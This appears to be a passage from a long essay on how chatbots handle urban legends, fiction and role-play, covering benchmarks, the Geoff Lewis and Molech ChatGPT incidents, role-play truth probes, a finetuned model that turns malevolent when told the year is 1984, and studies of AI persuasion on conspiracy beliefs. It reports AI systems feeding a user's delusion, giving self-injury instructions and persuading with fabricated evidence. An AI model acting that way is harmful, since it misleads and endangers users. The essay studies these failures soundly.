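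Training on labelled examples helped considerably. After training, RoBERTa-large, an older type of language model, scored 0.79 on finding hoaxes, even with about 100 real articles for every hoax. A classifier that used only the dates of the articles' edits scored 0.80.

The classifier that succeeded using edit dates may have been detecting that editors had already found the hoax. The hoaxes' edits clustered at the beginning and end of their histories, and the researchers attribute the later cluster to discussions about deleting them. Such a classifier would be less useful for a hoax that nobody had yet questioned. This weakens the support its success seems to give for judging a document by its history instead of its style. The language models in the study are also far weaker than current ones, so their scores don't indicate how today's chatbots would do.

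Tests on satire are more recent. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) uses sentences that mix languages. The best of five open models, Gemma 4 31B, reached 62.4% accuracy without special training, 63.6% when it reasoned step by step, and 73.9% after finetuning. The mixed languages may account for some of the difficulty. *WISE* (2025) reports 87.58% accuracy at separating satire from fake news, but its model was a small classifier trained for that task, not a chatbot.

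*Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) tests a different skill, explaining satire. The researchers gave models 1,000 articles from the satirical websites *The Onion* and *The Betoota Advocate* and scored how well the models explained the jokes. Part of the scoring separates what the text appears to report (the surface account) from what its writer means (the implied author). That distinction would also be useful for an SCP file, but a model that can explain a joke when asked might still miss one in a page from a web search.

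Researchers have studied urban legends too, but as a kind of text. *Why Do Urban Legends Go Viral?* (2016) examines the idea that legends are less detailed than news and more detailed than fairy tales. *Legends* (2020) discusses whether famous Reddit posts count as folklore. Neither tests whether a chatbot can tell a user which parts of a legend are true.

### How a benchmark could score a legend

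*TruthfulQA* gives a truth score of 0.1 out of 1 to an answer that mixes true and false statements. An answer that correctly traced the Backrooms photograph to Oshkosh but said that Async opened a portal in the 1980s would probably get that score. So might an answer that correctly called the portal fictional but gave the wrong location for the photograph. A researcher would need to score each claim separately to find out which kind of mistake a model makes.

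The mix of claims would also matter. The Backrooms example earlier had one true claim, one false, two that writers invented as fiction, and one unsettled. If a model only had to say whether each claim was true, always answering "no" would get three out of five right. If it had to choose between true, false, fictional and unsettled, always answering "false" would get only one right. The stricter scoring would also show whether a model can tell a fan's invention from a factual error, such as the claim that visitors can still see the yellow room.

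Some questions would have to give no hint that the subject is a legend, like the request for a warehouse safety plan. A fair test would also include real things that sound invented, so a model couldn't pass by treating every strange story as fiction.

Researchers could use famous legends to test what models have learned, but they would need new ones to test how models handle unfamiliar stories. They would have to keep the new legends private, because if they published them with an answer key, later models could learn from the key that the stories were invented. A high score would then no longer show that a model could recognise an unfamiliar legend.

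## Playing along with a legend

*TruthfulQA* and similar benchmarks treat every answer as a claim about the world, but people also ask chatbots for stories and games, in which a model can play a part instead of asserting a claim or describing the story. A user who asks a chatbot to play a guard at the SCP Foundation wants it to write false things, and a guard who kept mentioning that the statue was invented would ruin the scene.

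| What the model does | Example | When the example misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts | SCP-173 kills people who look away. | Always, because no statue can do this |
| Describes | In the SCP files, SCP-173 kills people who look away. | If the files tell a different story |
| Performs | Keep your eyes on it, doctor. I have to blink. | If the reader doesn't know that it is a scene |

Adding "in this story" to the guard's line would make it a description again. Whether the line is honest therefore depends on what the people involved know, which its wording doesn't show.

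### What both sides have to know

Players of the board game Diplomacy lie to one another about their plans, and nobody calls them dishonest afterwards, because they all agreed to play. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi makes an exception for such lies in an otherwise strict code of honesty. The code also exempts what Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or another character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to avoid deceptive actions, but a performance doesn't have to deceive anyone if both sides know it is one.

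A chatbot can judge what the user knows only from the conversation. An explicit request, such as "let's write an SCP story together", is good evidence that the user knows the legend is fiction. Style is weaker evidence, because someone who writes in the clipped language of a containment report is probably a fan but may believe the report is real. Labeling the reply as fiction does a fan little harm, but without a label, a believer gets an official-looking file that confirms the belief.

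A user who understands the game perfectly may also post a screenshot of it, which then circulates without its frame like any copied legend.

### Losing track of the game

Even an explicit agreement may not last through a long conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models strayed from their instructions within as few as eight rounds. One suspected cause is that the opening instruction makes up less and less of the text the model is continuing. In a game about a legend, the model might drop the character, which would do no harm, or it might stay in character while the user's opening remark that this is only a story loses its effect.

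What the user says also affects how far a model moves from its usual role as an assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this distance by having three open models play 275 roles, including a ghost, a bard and a consultant, and comparing their internal activity with that during ordinary answers. They then had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant role when the users wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the users described painful emotions or asked about the model's awareness.

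The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in how far a model was from its usual assistant role, so a change of subject can bring a model back. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B played a broker of inside information. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it had moved close enough to its usual role to refuse a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Asking a practical question may also bring the assistant back after a legend game. In another conversation, the same model was cautious at first, but after a simulated user kept insisting that it was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

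*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that some real conversations with chatbots also seemed to start as role-play or fiction and gradually became sincere. The paper further analyzes the logs from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied about 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots.

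Mehta and colleagues also estimated how long a delusional message influenced later ones. A user's message affected the chatbot strongly but briefly. With each further reply from the chatbot, the message's influence fell to about 22% of its previous level, while the influence of the chatbot's own earlier messages fell only to about 76%. A chatbot that has written as if a secret agency were real may therefore continue after the user has stopped encouraging it. A friend might have expressed doubt by then, but *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that chatbots tend to adapt to the user's tone and narrative.

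These estimates come from people who had been harmed, mostly by models that are now old, and they show which messages tended to follow which, not what caused them. The labels are also uncertain, because Moore and colleagues still found mistakes after revising the instructions for their automatic labelling many times to separate role-play from sincere statements. If researchers who can reread the whole log have trouble telling the two apart, a chatbot in the middle of the conversation probably will too.

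### Geoff Lewis and the containment entry

On 15 July 2025, Geoff Lewis, managing partner of the investment firm Bedrock and an early backer of OpenAI, posted a video on X about a hidden "non-governmental system". He said it had made him its main target, harmed more than 7,000 people and "extinguished" 12 lives. Two days later he posted screenshots of ChatGPT's answers to his prompts, according to Know Your Meme's *Geoff Lewis SCP Foundation Cyberpsychosis* (2025). One prompt began "Return the logged containment entry involving a non-institutional semantic actor" and told ChatGPT to confirm a "sealed classification".

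ChatGPT produced an entry with the number RZ-43.112-KAPPA, black bars after the words "Access Level", and an actor called "Mirrorthread". Another screenshot listed containment measures. Wilkins reported in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis* that other X users soon noticed the resemblance to SCP files. Lewis presented the output as a record of something real. He wrote that he had mapped the system over several years and that GPT had "independently recognized and sealed the pattern".

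The screenshots don't support the word "independently". The prompt already contained the log, the actor and the classification, so ChatGPT could only comply by inventing a matching file. The entry number, like an SCP item number, doesn't refer to any outside register.

Jeremy Howard, a digital fellow at Stanford, explained the resemblance in posts that Wilkins quotes in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*. The SCP Wiki has more than 30 million words, about 30 times as many as the Harry Potter books, and when a prompt is written in a style common in the training data, a model tends to reply in that style. Howard thought that Lewis had happened to use phrases typical of the wiki, and that ChatGPT's replies had then led Lewis to use more of them.

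The first half of this explanation is convincing, because a model trained to predict text should continue a containment report with more of the report. The second half is a guess about a conversation the public has seen only in a few screenshots. Max Spero, an AI entrepreneur, suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats had kept the theme going, but the screenshots don't show whether it did, or whether Lewis had ever heard of the SCP Foundation.

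Nobody can diagnose a person from a video and some screenshots, though several headlines treated the posts as signs of a mental illness. Two podcast hosts wondered whether it was performance art, and Lewis did not answer Wilkins's request for comment. If Lewis was knowingly performing, ChatGPT played along competently, but if he was sincere, it gave him false statements about a matter he took very seriously. The reply would have been the same in both cases, and the excerpts that Wilkins and Know Your Meme quote include nothing that would let a sincere reader know the file was made up.

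### An offering to Molech

The same month, a reader told *The Atlantic* about asking ChatGPT for an offering to Molech, a Canaanite god whom the Bible associates with child sacrifice. The reader had seen a television show that mentioned the god. The journalist Lila Shroff describes making similar requests in the magazine's *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025). ChatGPT played a cult leader and wrote rituals that included instructions for self-injury.

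Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Caught Encouraging Bloody Ritual for Molech, Demon of Child Sacrifice* that ChatGPT described a myth called "The Gate of the Devourer" and composed a litany for the user to recite. When one of Shroff's colleagues wrote that this was more encouraging than a Google search, ChatGPT answered, "Google gives you information. This? This is initiation." It also offered a "Ritual of Discernment" so that the user would never follow any voice blindly, including ChatGPT's own. This warning was part of the fiction, like the playful disclaimer on the SCP Wiki.

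*WIRED* magazine suggested that the ritual language echoed Warhammer 40,000, a tabletop war game with a huge body of fiction, in which Molech is a planet. This could reasonably explain some of the vocabulary, but it is hard to confirm, because horror films, fantasy novels and occult websites use similar words, and outsiders cannot trace a reply to particular training pages. Chatbot replies often mix such sources. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long conversations about subjects such as the chatbot's own consciousness and traces their imagery to both ancient and modern sources.

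If the game influenced the reply, that would help explain it but would not make it any safer. A priest in a Warhammer story can order a sacrifice because only characters get hurt. ChatGPT gave its instructions to the user, who would have had to carry them out on a real body. The injury would have been real even if both sides had known that the cult was imaginary. A performance is honest if both sides know it is fiction, but any instructions it gives the user must also be safe to follow.

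### Whether a model believes its lines

A chatbot that talks like a cult leader might still internally treat the cult's claims as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026) using historical characters, whose mistaken beliefs are fairly well known. They used ten named people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false claims the character would have believed and 120 on similar subjects the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light.

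To measure what a model treated as true, they used linear truth probes. A probe of this kind calculates a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal activity at the end of a statement. The researchers chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score separated 800 ordinary true statements from 800 false ones. They then rescaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

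They put the models into character in three main ways:

- Prompting: a system prompt described the character's identity, period and way of speaking.
- In-context learning: the prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name.
- Finetuning: the researchers trained the model on 300 answers written in character.

Llama 3.3 70B took on the character's identity in every test answer with the system prompt and in 98% with finetuning, but the probe scores changed little. Under all three methods, the scores for the character's false beliefs rose somewhat relative to those for other false claims but stayed below the range of true statements. Finetuning raised these scores by only 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. The result for in-context learning is the least informative, because even with 32 questions and answers the model took on the character in only about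 half of its answers.

The researchers also had the models state one of the character's false beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The finetuned Llama models stood by the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims the character would have accepted. They often withdrew the false claim but stayed in character, so a model could keep talking like Darwin while no longer claiming that the aether exists.

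More intensive training had larger effects. Open Character Training teaches a model a character's outlook from a written description, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. The researchers also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material makes it behave badly in general. They used bad medical advice as the harmful material.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score of false claims | Stood by a false claim | Reasoned from it in a later task |
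|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable because it covers different claims. The rise of 0.28, for instance, is for statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

A request to play an SCP researcher therefore probably doesn't make a model treat the statue as real. Slocum and colleagues' experiment with instructions to pretend also suggests this. But the probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, and a single challenge is a much milder test than months of conversation. The finding also does little to help a user who mistakes the performance for fact, because that user sees the model's lines but not the probe scores.

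### The Terminator in 1984

In the examples so far, a user's prompts led the model into a story. Finetuning can do this too, and can bring out parts of the story that the finetuning data left out. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces a paper's abstract that gives an example. In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a killer robot travels back to 1984 to murder a woman, and in the 1991 sequel a robot of the same model protects her son. The researchers finetuned a language model on benevolent goals that matched the good robot's. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the bad robot's malevolent goals.

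The finetuning had taught the model the opposite, so it must have learned to link 1984 with the killer earlier, most likely from the many pages about the films. In another of the paper's experiments, a model trained to give outdated bird names began answering unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,575 datasets, found through automated searches, that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways that people reading them would not expect. The searches kept only the successes, so the number doesn't show how often ordinary training has such effects.

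The Terminator model can be compared with people who act out a legend, although this is only an analogy and not a finding of the experiment. The model's behaviour partly fits Bill Ellis's broad definition of ostension, in which people pattern their actions on a shared story, because it followed the pattern of an existing story that many people know. Ellis doesn't require belief, so the comparison can leave open whether the model treated anything in the film as true. The date also worked rather like the cemetery in Glasgow, as a setting that evoked a particular story.

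The comparison also fails in other ways. Hardly anyone wonders whether *The Terminator* is true, so it isn't a legend. The Glasgow children chose to go hunting and did it together, whereas researchers selected the goals that pushed the model towards one character. The finer distinctions between kinds of ostension depend on intentions and sincere mistakes, and the abstract doesn't show that the model had either. The model may not even have followed a plot, since a strong association between the year, the robot and killing could have been enough to produce its behaviour.

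Researchers could test this with an invented story in which a kind machine turns cruel in a certain year. They would train one model on that story and another on a version that mentions the year, the machine and the cruelty equally often but makes a different character cruel. They would then finetune both models on the machine's kind goals and tell them it is that year. If only the first model turned cruel, it would have followed the plot and not just associated the machine and the year with cruelty.

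The biggest difference between a model and a person acting out a legend is in what they do. Dégh and Vázsonyi distinguish copycat murderers from actors, and a model that only states a robot's murderous goals in a chat is closer to an actor. A model that can run programs or send messages could do real damage in the same role. Its motive would also be harder to establish. Investigators in Waukesha could compare the girls' stated motive with what they had read. A model's account of its motives might be part of the role, so an investigator would have to examine its training data and test whether changing a detail such as the year changed what it did.

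## What a calibrated answer says

A speaker is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid explained the idea with a weather forecaster. Of all the days on which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about 30%, and the same should hold for every other figure:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{stated confidence} = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t$$

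*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies this standard to language models. It reprints charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward good answers.

Calibration alone doesn't make an answer useful. If 40 of 100 claims about legends are true, a model that gives all 100 a 40% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which 40 to believe.

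Dawid's forecaster also has the advantage that by midnight everyone can agree on whether it rained. Questions about legends are often too vague for that. Polybius, for example, is supposed to have been an arcade game that appeared around Portland, Oregon, in 1981, gave its players nightmares and amnesia, and vanished after men in black suits had collected its data. If a model gives a 30% chance that Polybius is "real", a believer and a sceptic who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether it was. The figure is also much too low for the claim that federal agents took an interest in Portland's arcades, which they did, and much too high for the claim that a machine erased memories.

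### Five claims instead of one

A better answer gives separate confidence levels to five claims:

1. The story circulates, and some people believe it.
2. It came from a particular place, time and author.
3. Certain things happen in it.
4. Certain real events are attached to it.
5. Certain questions about it remain open.

Each needs different evidence. A quick search is enough for the first, while the second needs dated copies of old pages. For the third, a model needs to know the story and also whether any of it happened. It can be 99% sure that the game causes amnesia in the legend and 99% sure that no such game existed, because the claim about amnesia carries what Lewis describes as an unspoken prefix, "in the story".

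The fourth claim is easy to get wrong because it usually combines the claim that an event took place with the claim that the event had something to do with the legend. A newspaper from the time may establish the first without supporting the second.

The fifth should name a specific gap, such as "Nobody knows who wrote the first version." The sentence "Much about Polybius remains a mystery" would be true of almost any subject, and it suggests that the machine may exist.

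### Polybius, claim by claim

The legend certainly circulates. *The Simpsons* and a Nine Inch Nails video have both featured the machine, and the technology site Input rates the story as only slightly less successful than Slender Man. People who tell the story disagree about the symptoms, so it is safer to say "in the legend, it made players ill" than to list specific ones.

The evidence against the machine is strong. Dunning (2013), in *Polybius*, an episode of the sceptical podcast *Skeptoid*, reported that no issue of *Electronic Games* from 1981 to 1984 mentions it, and found nothing in print before 2003. A society of arcade collectors lists one owner of an original, but the listing is a placeholder for that person's website about the legend. Hall (2025), in *Polybius*, an article for *The Skeptic*, adds that the photographs of cabinets show modern copies and that the only screenshots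 are of the title screen.

Developers did test unfinished games in Portland, sometimes in unlabelled cabinets, and magazines could easily have missed one. The lack of magazine coverage is therefore much better evidence against a commercial game called Polybius than against an odd machine that stood in an arcade for a few weeks. But to get from such a machine to the legend, a believer still has to add the name, the government agents and the amnesia, and each addition makes the claim less probable. Hall doubts that anyone could build a game with those effects today, let alone in 1981.

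The real events are better documented, though some more than others. On 29 November 1981 an Oregon newspaper reported that Brian Mauro, aged 12, had played *Asteroids* for more than 28 hours while trying to break the record. He stopped because of stomach trouble, which he blamed partly on all the Coke he had drunk. Input says he collapsed, but Hall finds no support for this in reports from the time.

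A second player, Michael Lopez, developed a migraine while playing *Tempest*. Dunning places this on the same day and in the same arcade, citing a 2012 article by the journalist Cat DeSpira. Uproxx's *‘The Polybius Conspiracy’ Explores The Reality* reports only that Lopez remembered falling ill there "right around the time" that Mauro stopped. A thirty-year-old memory is weaker evidence than a newspaper report from the same week, particularly for a date.

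Agents did visit Portland's arcades to look for machines that owners had converted for gambling, and they photographed the initials on high-score screens to find possible witnesses. Dunning dates the raids to ten days after the two players fell ill. But the newspaper article he cites ran on 9 December under a headline about someone admitting a gambling count, which normally happens some time after a raid. The ten days may be the gap between two newspaper stories, so "late 1981" is a safer date.

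Mauro would have had his stomach ache and the agents would have made their raids whether or not Polybius existed, so these events hardly change the odds that it did. Dunning therefore goes too far in calling the legend "nearly a docudrama", as does Input in concluding that in a way it is "entirely true". The events may explain where a storyteller found the material, but even that is a guess, because nobody has found a record of the legend from the 1980s. The storyteller could instead have used fiction, such as Robert Maxxe's novel *Arcade* (1984), in which a video game makes players lose their minds. Dunning takes the film *The Last Starfighter*, also from 1984, as a sign that the legend already existed, but the storyteller could just as well have borrowed from the film.

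The earliest known version is an entry on coinop.org, a website about arcade machines. The entry is dated 3 August 1998, but archived copies don't support that date, and some researchers think it dates from 6 February 2000. Its author is anonymous. Many people suspect Kurt Koller, who owned the site and later told a writer for *GamePro* magazine about the story. Input first describes this as impossible to confirm without a confession, but ends by calling Koller "almost certainly" the inventor. Hall starts with "a good chance" that the story was a stunt to promote the site and ends by treating that motive as a fact. Neither gives further evidence about the author in between.

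Other people have added to the confusion. The games site PCGamesN credits someone called Windler with first naming the game's supposed publisher, Sinneslöschen (clumsy German for "sense delete"), although Dunning found the name in the coinop.org entry. In 2006 a user calling himself Steven Roach claimed to have worked on the game. Input reports that the documentary maker Stuart Brown later tracked him down and concluded that he had made it all up.

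"Polybius is a real game" is true of later games with that name, but not of the 1981 machine in the legend. Rogue Synapse released a *Polybius* in 2007 as an "attempt to recreate" the original "as it might have existed in 1981", and Llamasoft released another for the PlayStation 4 in 2017. Llamasoft's Jeff Minter claimed to have played the 1981 machine in Basingstoke, England, but later admitted that this was his contribution to the hoax.

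### When a guess costs too much

A model that has read all this might think Koller probably wrote the entry. Whether it should say so depends on how bad a mistake would be. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores no better than a mistake, and a model that always guesses will beat one that admits uncertainty.

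They propose adding a threshold $t$ to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with confidence $p$, the average score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that answers at 60% confidence gains 0.6 points on average from being right and loses $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ from being wrong, a net loss of 0.6.

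Here is the rule applied to Polybius, with a threshold of 0.75. The confidence levels are illustrative.

| Claim | Confidence | Average score for stating it |
|---|---|---|
| The story was on coinop.org by early 2000 | 97% | 0.88 |
| Mauro felt ill after a very long game of *Asteroids* | 95% | 0.80 |
| Lopez fell ill in the same arcade on the same day | 80% | 0.20 |
| Koller wrote the entry | 70% | −0.20 |
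| Koller wrote it to promote the site | 60% | −0.60 |

The last claim can never be more probable than the one above it, because it includes it. Input's "almost certainly" covers both.

A model whose confidence in a specific answer falls below the threshold can still make a vaguer claim with high confidence, such as "Many people suspect the site's owner, but nobody has confirmed it". Kalai and colleagues give the example of a birthday, where a model that can't give the exact date might still correctly answer "sometime in autumn". For a legend, an answer like this is usually more helpful than "I don't know".

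Choosing a threshold means judging how much harm a mistake would do. At $t = 0.5$ a mistake loses 1 point, and at $t = 0.9$ it loses 9. Naming a living person as a hoaxer should require a higher threshold than guessing which cartoon used the legend first. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the problem and the user, but they think tailoring it is impractical for a benchmark, so they want the instructions to state a threshold. In an ordinary conversation nobody states one, so the model has to infer it.

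The rule also assumes that the model's confidence is reliable. Slocum and colleagues' finetuned models were often confident of claims that researchers had invented, and a threshold wouldn't have stopped them from repeating those claims. The rule doesn't help when the model has misunderstood the question, either. Someone who asks whether Polybius is a real game may have just seen a game by that name in the PlayStation store.

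### A short answer about Polybius

If a user asks "Was Polybius real?", a good answer could be as short as this:

> No, Polybius is an urban legend about an arcade game that supposedly appeared around Portland, Oregon, in 1981, gave players amnesia and nightmares, and disappeared after men in black collected its data. Nobody has found an original machine, or any mention of one from the 1980s. The earliest known version of the story is a web page from about 2000, and nobody has confirmed who wrote it. In 1981 a Portland boy did feel ill after playing *Asteroids* for 28 hours, and federal agents did investigate local arcades for illegal gambling, but there is no sign that either event involved Polybius. The Polybius games you can play now came later.

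The answer covers all five claims without percentages. "No" is appropriate at about 99% confidence, and "nobody has confirmed" marks the open question. Numbers would be more exact, but they can sound absurd in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model's reply that it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

The answer omits Lopez because his story adds little and its date is uncertain, and it omits Koller because the user didn't ask who was responsible. If the question had been "Who invented Polybius?", the answer should start with the anonymous web page and could mention that people suspect the site's owner. Either version should say there is no sign of a connection if it mentions the real events, since readers could otherwise easily take them as evidence that the machine existed.

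### Three policies for answering

This answer puts the reality status first. People who favour that policy are concerned about readers who don't already know whether the legend is real, like those Google's SCP summaries failed, and they think a label would only slightly inconvenience fans. A strict version, discussed on thezvi's blog, is that by default a model should never say "that which is not" unless the user reasonably expects it to, for example after asking for a story. A commenter there objected that even with this exception, the default would tend to make a model less creative and less willing to speculate.

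A second policy is to stay inside the fiction once the user has signalled it. Someone who writes "I've just put a quarter into Polybius. Describe what I see" has asked for a scene. On this view, a reply that opens with the history of coinop.org treats a competent adult as confused and doesn't do what they asked.

Published guidelines allow models both to answer factually and to play along. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The Spec includes the principle "Seek the truth together", but most of its guidelines are defaults that users and developers can override within fixed limits, according to a summary by OpenAI. Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't count playing a character as lying. Neither exception helps much when it is unclear whether the user is playing along with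 the legend.

The threshold formula can be adapted to that problem. Suppose that playing along with a user who believes the legend is nine times as bad as interrupting one who is playing. The model should then stay in the fiction only if it is more than 90% sure that the user is playing. A direct request for a scene would normally meet that threshold. When a message falls short because it only uses the legend's vocabulary, the model could give the label in half a sentence and then continue the story.

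Many folklorists, with good reason, follow a third policy of reporting what tellers believe without ruling on whether it is true. In *The Terror That Comes in the Night* (1982), David Hufford studied the Newfoundland tradition of the Old Hag, in which people wake unable to move, sense a presence in the room and feel a weight on their chest. He found people who described the same attack without having heard of the Old Hag, and argued that the experience had helped to produce the tradition, whereas scholars had tended to assume the reverse. Sleep researchers call the experience sleep paralysis. A scholar who dismissed the accounts as superstition would have missed a real phenomenon, and many of the people who gave them had reasoned sensibly from what had happened to them.

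Some people say they remember playing Polybius. Input suggests that they may be thinking of *Tempest*, or of *Cube Quest*, a striking game whose laserdisc machines were expensive to repair and didn't stay in use for long. A person could therefore accurately remember a strange game but have the wrong name for it. When a user describes such a memory, it would be better for a chatbot to ask what they remember than to tell them that they are mistaken.

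But Hufford's method gives a reason to judge whether the machine existed. His case was strong because people had the experience before they knew the tradition. Nobody has produced a dated account of Polybius from before the coinop.org entry, so all the reports could depend on that entry.

If an answer doesn't say whether a legend is true, readers may also assume that the evidence is evenly balanced. In 2003, *GamePro* brought the Polybius legend to a wide audience with an article that judged it "inconclusive". The local-history site Offbeat Oregon gives a better answer, calling the legend almost certainly untrue while still treating it as part of Oregon's history, alongside the state's tales of buried pirate loot.

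The first policy is the best default, because the other two depend on knowing something about the user. The second is appropriate after a clear request, until the user asks a practical question. The third suits personal experiences and living religious traditions, where a model often can't settle the matter and the user may not have asked it to.

### Whether evidence changes a believer's mind

A calibrated answer matters more because believers may respond to evidence, though many psychologists used to assume they ignored it. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they themselves had named, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The study didn't establish which part of the conversation was responsible.

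In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model restated it in a sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true") before and after talking to the AI.

| Experiment | What happened in the conversation | Average fall in belief |
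|---|---|---|
| First | The AI argued with evidence | 10.9 points |
| First | The AI informed without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| First | The AI used about half as many words | 13.8 |
| First | Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| First | The AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | The AI argued with evidence | 14.6 |
| Second | The AI sent a single tailored message | 11.8 |
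| Second | The AI chatted about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only removing evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. In that condition, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. This suggests that saying "it's just a hoax" will do little to change a believer's mind, however kindly the model says it, and that the dates and searches are worth including in an answer about Polybius.

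*On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in OpenAI's first Model Spec. The AI that set out relevant facts with no instruction to persuade did about as well as the one that argued, so a model could follow both defaults and still give a believer good reasons to reconsider.

The effects were partial. Average belief in the main condition ended at about 70 in the first experiment and 66 in the second, still well on the "true" side of the scale. Among participants who began above the midpoint, 16.5% and 23.1%, respectively, ended below it. The first experiment could also detect only large differences, of about six or seven points, so it doesn't show that shorter replies work better. The messages were also tailored, and a believer impressed by the FBI raids needs to hear about the gambling machines rather than back issues of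 *Electronic Games*.

Legends may also differ from conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) included people who named some other belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief in these other claims fell by about 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. Paranormal legends are probably more like these other claims. But participants named one only if they had no conspiracy theory to report, so the difference may be due to the people rather than the beliefs.

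Researchers disagree about whether it matters who seems to be speaking. Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and found no significant difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief in COVID-19 theories fell by 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. That comparison left out 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human, which may have affected the result, although they resembled the others in most respects. An honest chatbot couldn't use any such difference, because it would have to pretend to be a person.

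More worryingly, specific details can also make falsehoods persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, which probably describes many people who ask about a legend. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Belief rose by 11.9 points among people who heard the case for the theory and fell by 12.9 among those who heard the case against it. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative, even though an automated fact-check found that 22.8% of the claims in them were plainly false. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure about chemtrails after the model made up evidence, then dropped to 10% when a second conversation corrected it.

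When the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote a theory fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk hardly changed. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Some of the remaining effect may come from false claims, which still made up 5.9% of the total. But a model can also mislead with true statements. A boy did fall ill in a Portland arcade, the FBI watched the machines, and the CIA ran a secret mind-control programme called MKUltra. An answer made up of those three facts would pass a fact-check and leave its reader more inclined to believe in Polybius.

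### Spoiled play, false balance and repetition

When somebody asks whether a legend is real, they have usually stopped playing, at least for a moment, so the model should label it. Labels can still spoil a legend, even for people who know the truth, because much of the pleasure lies in not being quite sure. The model therefore doesn't need to repeat the label in every later reply. If somebody asks for the story instead, the model can tell it properly.

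Giving each of the five claims its own confidence level avoids false balance, as long as the wording keeps those levels distinct. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* criticises presenting "both sides" as a crude way for an AI company to look unbiased, and recommends teaching models to distinguish facts from values. People can reasonably differ over whether Polybius is a good story, but an answer that sets "believers say" against "sceptics say" wrongly implies that the machine's existence and non-existence deserve equal weight. The claims give believers some real events and an open question. That question is who wrote a web page, and the answer shouldn't make it sound like a question about mind control.

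A third objection is that any answer repeats the legend, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have come across it before. Someone who asks about Polybius already knows the name, so repeating it can do little harm. New details are riskier, and there is no reason to volunteer Steven Roach's invented account of developing the game to someone who hasn't heard that story.

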